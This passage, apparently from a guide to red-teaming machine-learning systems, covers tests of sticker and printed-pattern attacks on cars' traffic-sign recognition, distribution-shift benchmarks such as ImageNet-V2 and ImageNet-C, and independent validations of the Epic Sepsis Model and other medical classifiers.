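| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues divided the approach into nine distance ranges and reported an average attack success rate of 71.2%. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, mostly because the sign was too far away to detect. The stickers therefore added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without them.

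They then put the measured rates for this attack and four other combinations of attack and detector into a driving simulator. The simulated car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. It never crossed the stop line, because it always recognised the sign before it needed to brake. For example, under one of the other attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph.

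This is good evidence that a high frame score can exaggerate the danger, but the simulation also made things easier for the car. It dropped detections independently at random, as in the first row of the table of failure patterns. If a real detector's failures come in long runs, a car could miss the sign on some passes even with the same average rates.

### Printed patterns that cars read as signs

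A later experiment, by a team that included two of the same researchers, indicates that attacks developed on research models can work more reliably on cars than the commercial tests might suggest. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that resemble advertisements or street art but that a detector identifies as road signs. They developed the patterns on open models and then tried them on two commercial cars, without access to either car's software.

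The researchers drove each car past a printed pattern ten times in each scenario, with the pattern straight ahead or off to the side. A passenger watched the displays, which showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of all passes.

The car's memory of signs it had already recognized probably helped the attack. In separate tests on an open detector, the detector mistook the printed pattern for a stop sign in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with memory would still be fooled every time. If one recognition is enough to fool the car and frames are independent, the chance of fooling it within ten frames at night is 1 − 0.522^10, or 99.8%. A low per-frame success rate can therefore understate the threat from a fake sign. When the attack hides a real sign, the car may need only one frame in which it recognizes the sign,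 so a high success rate can overstate the threat.

It is less clear how much optimising the pattern contributed in the tests on cars. Ma and colleagues describe no test runs with an ordinary print of similar shape and colours, and a detector may accept a crude imitation. When they generated stop signs without the lettering, only 19% of human participants recognised a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of images. Their digital tests partly answer this objection, because the success rate fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits without the part of the search that rewards detection. The same comparison on the two cars would have settled the question for those systems.

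People also sometimes mistook the patterns for signs, so the detector's answer was not obviously wrong to everyone. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought one of the finished attacks showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

### Planning a road test

A road test should first define failure as something the vehicle does, such as crossing the stop line without stopping when a stop sign is hidden, or braking unnecessarily for a fake one. Both sets of commercial tests relied on the display, which shows that the car recognised a sign but not that it would have acted on it. If the product only informs the driver, the display is the right measure, but the tester should check whether the sign appears there while the driver still has time to brake.

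The procedure can then follow these steps.

1. Drive past an unaltered sign of the same size in the same place, alternating with the altered one so that changes in the light affect both equally. For an attack that creates a fake sign, use a print with similar colours and shape but no optimised pattern.
2. After each pass, move the car away from the site and make sure it has cleared its memory. Ma and colleagues did this on the advice of the earlier commercial study. Otherwise, the car may display a sign it remembers from the previous pass.
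3. Repeat the passes at the speeds drivers use on that kind of road, in daylight and at night, with the sign at different distances from the lane. Include approaches in which the sign comes into view late, such as around a bend.
4. Count each pass once, however many frames it contains, and report the results for each vehicle and condition separately.

A slower car gives the system more chances to recognise a sign. A camera that records 30 frames a second captures about 268 frames over 20 metres at 5 mph, but only 38 at 35 mph. A very slow test makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack must work in every frame, and makes faking a sign easier, because the fake needs to register only once. The 5 mph results from the four cars may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work at normal road speeds and overstate how well fake signs work.

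The number of passes limits what the tester can conclude. If an attack succeeds on all n passes, and the passes are independent, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 37% for three passes, 74% for ten and 90% for thirty. An attack that succeeds in all three runs, as in the first commercial tests, could therefore still fail more often than it works.

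To estimate the effect of the stickers, testers subtract the failure rate on control passes, which are run without stickers, from the rate with them. If a car crosses the line on 12 of 30 passes with stickers (40%) and on 3 of 30 without them (10%), the stickers account for about 30 percentage points of the 40% failure rate. The owner also has to fix the fault that makes the car cross the line when there is no attack.

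Frame-by-frame results are still worth keeping because they show the distance at which an attack stopped working. Wang and colleagues found that the older attacks failed where the car had to decide whether to brake, so they designed a new one around the braking distance and the sign's apparent size as the car approaches. In simulation, the new attack raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70 percentage points. A red team whose stickers fail on the road should make the same adjustment before reporting that the car is safe from stickers.

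## ImageNet classifiers on a newly collected test set and on degraded images

The stop-sign detector missed most unaltered signs more than 15 metres away, so it could fail without an attacker. Researchers have studied such failures most thoroughly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They have gathered new photographs by the original procedure to test whether classifiers remain as accurate on them, and they have degraded the original photographs with noise, blur and simulated weather.

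### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input and y its true class. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each class occurs, and P(y given x) how likely an input is to belong to each class. The name for a distribution shift depends on which of these changes.

| What changes | In symbols | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(x) changes, P(y given x) stays the same | Covariate shift | A classifier trained on daytime photographs receives night-time ones. A cat is still a cat. |
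| The class frequencies | P(y) changes, P(x given y) stays the same | Label shift | A spam filter moves from a mailbox with 40% spam to one with 1%. |
| The relation between input and class | P(y given x) changes | Concept shift | New annotators label an ornate chair "chair", where the old ones wrote "throne". |

Label shift is the easiest to deal with, because its effect can be calculated without new labelled data. Suppose the spam filter gives an email a probability of 0.88, or odds of 7.33 to 1, and that this figure was accurate in the first mailbox. In the second mailbox, the correct odds are

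7.33 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 0.11,

which is a probability of about 10%. Covariate shift usually requires new inputs with reliable labels. Concept shift is invisible to a tester who has only unlabelled inputs, because the inputs can look exactly as they did before.

Real shifts are often mixtures. The ageing of malware detectors can involve all three.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

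Developers had compared their designs on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so some of the apparent progress might have come from tuning to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building ImageNet-V2, a new test set as similar to the old one as they could make it.

Recht et al. took candidate photographs for the new test set from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates with the name and definition of a class, and picked the images that showed it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who picked it, which roughly measures how clearly the image shows its class.

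The grids also included some of the original test images, so the researchers had selection frequencies for both collections. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the pattern in the old set, then removed wrongly labelled images by hand. This fixed the class frequencies and was meant to keep the labelling rule the same.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows five of the networks.

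| Network | Original images | New images | Rank on original | Rank on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain a fall of this size, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. Tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. If it had been the main cause, the newest networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

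new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. An equal loss for every network would also fit this pattern, so the result doesn't rule out all forms of tuning to the original test set.

The choice of images affected accuracy much more than the researchers had expected. They built two other test sets from the same Flickr candidates, one from images that at least 70% of workers had picked and one from the ten most frequently picked images in each class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for the first and 2.1 points higher for the second. It varied by 14 points across the three new sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

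### Were the new photographs harder?

The workers' judgements gave ImageNet-V2 an average selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the original, so it should have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that these figures were misleading because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of that frequency.

An invented example shows how the noise introduces a bias. Suppose every image is either clear, so that 90% of all possible workers would pick it, or doubtful, so that 60% would. In the original test set, 90% of images are clear, but in the unfiltered Flickr pool only 30% are. Exactly eight of ten workers will pick a clear image 19% of the time and a doubtful one 12% of the time. Given these rates and the starting proportions, an image that eight of ten workers picked has a 94% chance of being clear if it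 came from the original test set, but only a 41% chance if it came from Flickr. Images with this same score therefore have an average true selection frequency of 88% in the original test set and 72% in the Flickr pool.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both test sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear after all. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened the workers. They also found signs of the bias in the first team's own data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

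They then estimated how accurate the networks would have been on new images that were truly as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new workers' judgements reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements are still noisy, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model of the true selection frequencies, which reduced the fall to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

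The 3.6-point estimate depends on that model, and a simpler correction left 4.6 points. Other biases could also account for part of the remaining drop. For instance, some workers are more willing than others to select images. The original images had also by then passed two rounds of human checks, made years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

The correction also changes the slope of the line to 1.01, give or take 0.09, which removes the evidence that newer networks gained more on new images than on old ones. The suspicion about tuning remains unsupported, because tuning would have produced a slope well below 1.

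For a red team, the dispute changes the explanation for the drop in accuracy more than its importance. The networks did misclassify those photographs, and an owner whose users send slightly unclear pictures should expect a similar drop. But it would be wrong to say that accuracy falls by 12 points on new photographs *of the same difficulty*. A team that collects its own test set can avoid this mistake by having one group of annotators choose the images and another group rate the clarity of both old and new images.

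### The line, and distance above it

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why the points fall on a line. Suppose each network has a level of skill s, each image has a difficulty d, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a share. If difficulties also follow a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

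Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

Moving to a harder test set raises μ for every network. If σ stays the same, every network's converted accuracy falls by the same amount. The published figures come close to this. PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, or 0.36 standard deviations, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, or 0.31. Recht and colleagues caution that this model only illustrates how a line could arise.

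The line creates a problem for anyone who claims to have made a classifier more robust, because any gain in ordinary accuracy also raises accuracy on shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts.

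A network with 80% accuracy on the original images should reach 68.6% on the new ones, according to the formula for ImageNet-V2. If it reaches 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. Taori and colleagues fit their line to rescaled accuracies, so their figures differ slightly. They also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when a developer adds a defence to a network. A defence that few owners would want, because it lowers accuracy on both test sets, could still move the network above the line.

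Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, many of which were trained or designed to be more robust. On new collections of ordinary photographs, almost none of these measures made a network more accurate than its score on the original test set predicted. The main exception was training on far more data, but the gains were small. In the best case, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. More data alone was not enough, since another network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

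*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also found strong correlations between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data outside ImageNet, including for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificially degraded images and for tissue slides in the Camelyon17 dataset.

The linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on another test set can also break down completely. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, but above its accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. If a red team builds a test set from one model's mistakes, the slope will change in a similar way near that model's accuracy, and the scores will exaggerate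 the difference between that model and slightly better ones.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that the correlation can become negative when training data contain errors and many irrelevant features, or when a misleading shortcut overshadows the real signal. The word "george" in the spam filter is such a shortcut. A developer who chose the filter with the best accuracy on the original office's mail could be choosing the worst one for new customers.

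### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

New photographs are expensive to collect, and it is often unclear what makes them harder to classify. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) instead alters the existing test images by computer, so the tester knows exactly what has changed. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Three add noise, four add blur (from poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion or zoom), and four imitate snow, frost, fog or changes in brightness. The other four change the contrast, stretch parts of the image, enlarge its pixels or compress the file.

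Raw error rates are hard to average across corruptions, because fog hides an object far more than extra brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 results, and lower is better.

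The error rates below are invented, but they give the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for a ResNet-50.

| Error rate (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 69 | 82 | 93 | 98 | 98 | 440 |
| Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 | 42 | 56 | 73 | 88 | 93 | 352 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 48 | 53 | 59 | 66 | 74 | 300 |
| Brightness, ResNet-50 | 26 | 29 | 33 | 38 | 45 | 171 |

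The corruption error is 352 / 440 = 80% for noise and 171 / 300 = 57% for brightness, with a mean of 68.5%. The ResNet-50's published score over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

The ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet reflects its lower error rate on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. A relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean error rate from every entry. For noise, the sums become 232.5 for the ResNet-50 and 222.5 for AlexNet, and the ratio rises to 104%, so noise reduces the ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. The published relative score over all 15 corruptions is 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs, which fits the later finding that most networks stay on the line.

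The rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because a network can learn to cope with one kind of blur without coping with others. Scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the procedure. The average also gives frosted glass the same weight as poor light, so the owner of an indoor camera would learn more from a few relevant corruptions, weighted by how often they occur.

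### Turning up the severity

Simulated fog is a crude imitation of real fog. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make more realistic changes. A tester can adjust the strength of each change continuously, for example from a little snow around an object to enough to half bury it. The researchers trained a small add-on to the generator for each combination of class and change. Increasing the strength of a snow add-on adds more snow while leaving most of the scene unchanged.

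The published test set has about 192,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. It covers six kinds of bad weather and eight styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy, at five severities. Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on it and found that their ranking could change with severity. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the models it was compared with at low severity but worse at high severity. In the cartoon style, the ranking was the same at every severity.

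A single average hides this kind of crossover. Suppose one classifier loses 1, 2, 5, 20 and 32 points of accuracy at the five severities and another loses 12 points at each. Both lose 12 points on average, but the first is much better for a camera used only in light snow, and the second for one often used in blizzards.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier misclassified it. Failures from snow built up gradually, whereas most cartoon failures came at about the same strength. They suggest that some classifiers switch to the ImageNet class "comic book" at that point, which would be wrong by the label but a fair description of the picture.

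The image generator can distort an object until it no longer belongs to its class, so the researchers built an automatic filter. In a hand-labelled sample, the filter removed 88% of the distorted images but also 12% of the good ones. A user study found that about 1% of the final images still didn't show their class. The generated weather may also be too mild, since a classifier kept more of its accuracy on it than on real photographs of bad weather. The real photographs also differed in quality and size, which may account for part of the gap.

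### What counts as unfamiliar

The classifiers in CNS-Bench still lost accuracy in 2025. With AlexNet's accuracy loss set to 1, the standard ViT's loss was 0.93. A network of the same general type and size, trained with a more modern recipe, had a loss of 0.61, and VMamba, the best design in that comparison, had a loss of 0.57. Training therefore mattered at least as much as design. These are research networks built for ImageNet's classes, so their scores are a poor guide to the large general-purpose models of 2026.

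Such models learn from enormous collections of web images, which makes a good score ambiguous. A cartoon dog is a strange input for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. It isn't strange for a network that has already processed millions of cartoons. Dünkel and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why a ViT first trained on a larger labelled collection did better, scoring 0.72 instead of 0.93. (First training the network without labels, on the smaller collection alone, helped more and gave 0.64, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.)

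Earlier results from Taori and colleagues fit the same suspicion. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, some networks trained on extra data were as much as 29 points above the line, while the gains on ordinary new photographs were one or two points. Some of the extra data came from a billion Instagram images, which probably include many paintings and sculptures.

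Effective robustness is also harder to define for these models. The line compares accuracy on data like the training set with accuracy on data unlike it. For a model trained on web data, the original ImageNet photographs from Flickr are not necessarily more like the training set than the other test images are, and the training set may include the test images themselves.

A red team can use photographs taken after the model's training data was collected, or private ones that were never online. But new photographs can differ in other ways. Recht and colleagues kept to the old upload dates because cars and mobile phones had changed so much in a decade. Running an older network with known training data on the same photographs helps show how hard they are.

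Large-scale training can also change which design performs better. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, tested a network built to handle quarter-turn rotations of an image consistently. With no earlier training, it outperformed its conventional counterpart by 1.5 to 15 points under three natural shifts. It also led by an average of 10 points on ordinary test images, but trailed there by almost 3 when both networks were first trained on ImageNet. A red team should therefore test the trained model that the owner will use, since results from other networks of the same design may not apply to it.

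### Average damage and worst-case damage

ImageNet-C and the pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 both alter images, but robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier withstands every permitted change, while ImageNet-C takes an average. For a set of corruptions C,

corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c in C, of the share of images with f(c(x)) = y,

where f(c(x)) is the classifier's answer for the corrupted image.

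If a classifier gets 74 of an image's 75 corrupted versions right, its average accuracy on that image is 98.7%, but the image would count as a failure if an attacker could choose which version to use.

Improving average performance does little for the worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they trained a network on noisy digits. Evidence from 2019 and 2020 is mixed on whether improving the worst case helps the average. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as ordinary networks. Across the ImageNet networks that Taori and colleagues studied, effective robustness to pixel attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (−0.05). The correlation for robustness to corruptions was only slightly higher, at 0.24.

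Adversarial training helped more when the shift consisted of small changes. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on its worst frame in short runs of video frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line on one such collection and 4.9 on another. But their ordinary accuracy was lower to begin with, so on the first collection their worst-frame accuracy was still 8.5 points below that of comparable networks without the defence. On ImageNet-R, however, one adversarially trained network gained 5.7 points of actual accuracy.

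A defence that fails against attackers may still be useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, on sequences of images with slight noise, blur or movement. With the defence, the network's predictions changed 41% less often within a sequence. Someone whose only problem is flickering labels on a camera feed could reasonably keep using it.

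## A sepsis warning model checked by outside hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, so a classifier can lose accuracy when it is moved from one to another. One of the best-documented cases is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use to warn staff about sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. The model's maker, Epic Systems, also sells the electronic record software that supplies the model's data.

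The original model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the two-feature spam filter but with many more features. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

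### The first independent check

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnostic code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 7% of stays involved sepsis.

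The model's AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic's own documents had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The table shows the model's results at the hospital's threshold, a score of 6.

| | Model alerts | Model doesn't alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

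The true positive rate (sensitivity) was 33% and the false positive rate was 17%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because only 183, about one in 38 of all alerts, were for septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

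Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more than the 1,709 cases already missed. The threshold can't explain the low AUC either, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, since its customers can see the formula and its inputs.

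Singh traced the gap mainly to the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating, since his team and Epic had defined sepsis differently.

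The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals using the same formula. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals over more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

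### Predictions that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics for a patient. The original model uses antibiotics as a feature, so its score jumps at 10:15 and sets off an alert. At 11:00, laboratory results show that the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Testers who compare the time of the alert with the time the patient met the definition would count this as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had acted 15 minutes before the alert.

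These times are invented, but the order of events is typical. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, staff had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

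Kamran and colleagues took these orders as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. They then scored the model three times, discarding more of its later predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUC | Septic stays flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

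In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct is about the same as the share of stays with sepsis, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random. Kamran and colleagues call the problem "label leakage", which to model builders means that a feature gives away the answer. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes a separate evaluation, which also concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had acted.

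Leakage may not explain the whole difference between the rows. A patient's record contains less information early in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues counted significantly fewer clinical orders at the earlier cutoff. Their method also takes the highest score from each stay, and the number of scores varies between stays. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 250 scores. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, after 15 scores or fewer. Even if the scores were random, the highest of 250 would usually beat the highest of 15. This probably lowers the last AUC, so 0.47 is weak evidence that the model ranked patients backwards. The same bias probably raises the AUC in the first row, because septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours in all.

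A red team can repeat this test on any model that predicts an event people are also watching for. The team needs the times of each prediction, the event and the first human action that shows someone suspected it. If accuracy falls sharply when the testers exclude predictions made after that action, the model's predictions mostly reflected what the staff already believed.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals adapt it using data from their own past patients before switching it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just introduced it. To compare the sites, they chose a threshold for each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

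| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at all four sites, and moving the cutoff back to the first sign of clinical suspicion lowered its AUC by no more than 0.03. That is a large improvement on the original, although most alerts were still false. The encounters in the last row belong to patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients. The results therefore describe only about 70% of septic patients at Michigan.

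The alerts were live during this study, so they could have affected which patients were labeled septic. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as septic only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and so help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. The researchers doubt this had much effect, because the sites had already been using alerts from the old version and their sepsis rates didn't change.

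Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version silently. For almost six months, it scored patients at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone the results. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under the CDC's. Because the AUC for the same predictions varies with the definition, a fair comparison between two studies has to use one definition for both.

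Dutta and colleagues also cut off predictions at the first clinical action and concluded that this caused no significant loss. However, when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which casts some doubt on that conclusion. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cutoff also changed which patients were compared.

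An AUC of 0.89 also depends on including many easy cases. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, one in ten of whom had sepsis, the AUC was 0.75.

Warning times need similar care. The median warning before Sepsis-3 onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model that warns four hours before onset could therefore still alert three hours after clinicians would have started treatment. However, eight written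 cases are a small sample, and clinicians answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

None of these figures measures whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a study of the original model in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still running the original model in August 2025, and 95 had the new version.

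### Tissue slides from five hospitals

It is hard to say why the sepsis model did worse in one hospital than in another, because the patients, the record-keeping and the definition of sepsis can all differ at once. Camelyon17 allows a more controlled comparison. It is a collection of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) adapted it for WILDS, a set of benchmarks for testing classifiers under realistic distribution shifts. They cut the slides into about 450,000 small square patches, and the classifier predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour.

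The test takes four steps.

1. Train the classifier on patches from three of the hospitals, keeping some back.
2. Use a fourth hospital to choose settings such as the length of training.
3. Measure accuracy on the patches kept back from the three training hospitals.
4. Measure accuracy on the fifth hospital, which has played no part so far.

Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 93.2% on the three familiar hospitals and 70.3% on the fifth. The task is the same everywhere, so the drop probably comes mainly from differences in how hospitals stain and scan their slides and in their patients. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make a classifier rely on patterns that hold in every hospital, but none beat ordinary training on the fifth hospital.

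The 23-point drop can't be generalized to other hospitals, because Koh and colleagues chose a fifth hospital whose slides looked especially different. Its patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same stain and patient, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent images. Accuracy on the fifth hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about six points, although only the random starting conditions changed. A red team that trains and tests a single model could therefore get a misleadingly good or bad result by luck. To learn more from a few hospitals, it can leave out each one in turn and report every result separately.

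### A chest drain as a shortcut

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data for a reason that won't hold where the classifier is needed. Antibiotic orders were a shortcut feature in the sepsis model, and signs of treatment can be one in an X-ray. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the image. A classifier that relies on the tube can score well on patients who are already being treated.

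Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined this case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their network detected collapsed lungs in a large public collection of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. The collection's labels didn't mention drains, so a radiologist reviewed the images and recorded which ones showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A warning would matter most for the patients without a drain.

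Worst-group accuracy is designed to expose this kind of failure. The tester divides the test set into groups, measures accuracy in each, and reports the lowest result:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over groups g, of the share of examples in g that the classifier gets right.

The table gives invented counts for 1,000 X-rays.

| Group | Images | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
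| No collapsed lung | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, with drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 939 | 93.9% |

The overall accuracy is 93.9%, but the worst-group accuracy is 40%. A tester has to think of the right groups first, and results for small groups are uncertain. The worst group has only 20 images, so the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. If a tester tries dozens of small groups, one will probably look bad by chance, so it is worth collecting more examples of the worst group before reporting it.

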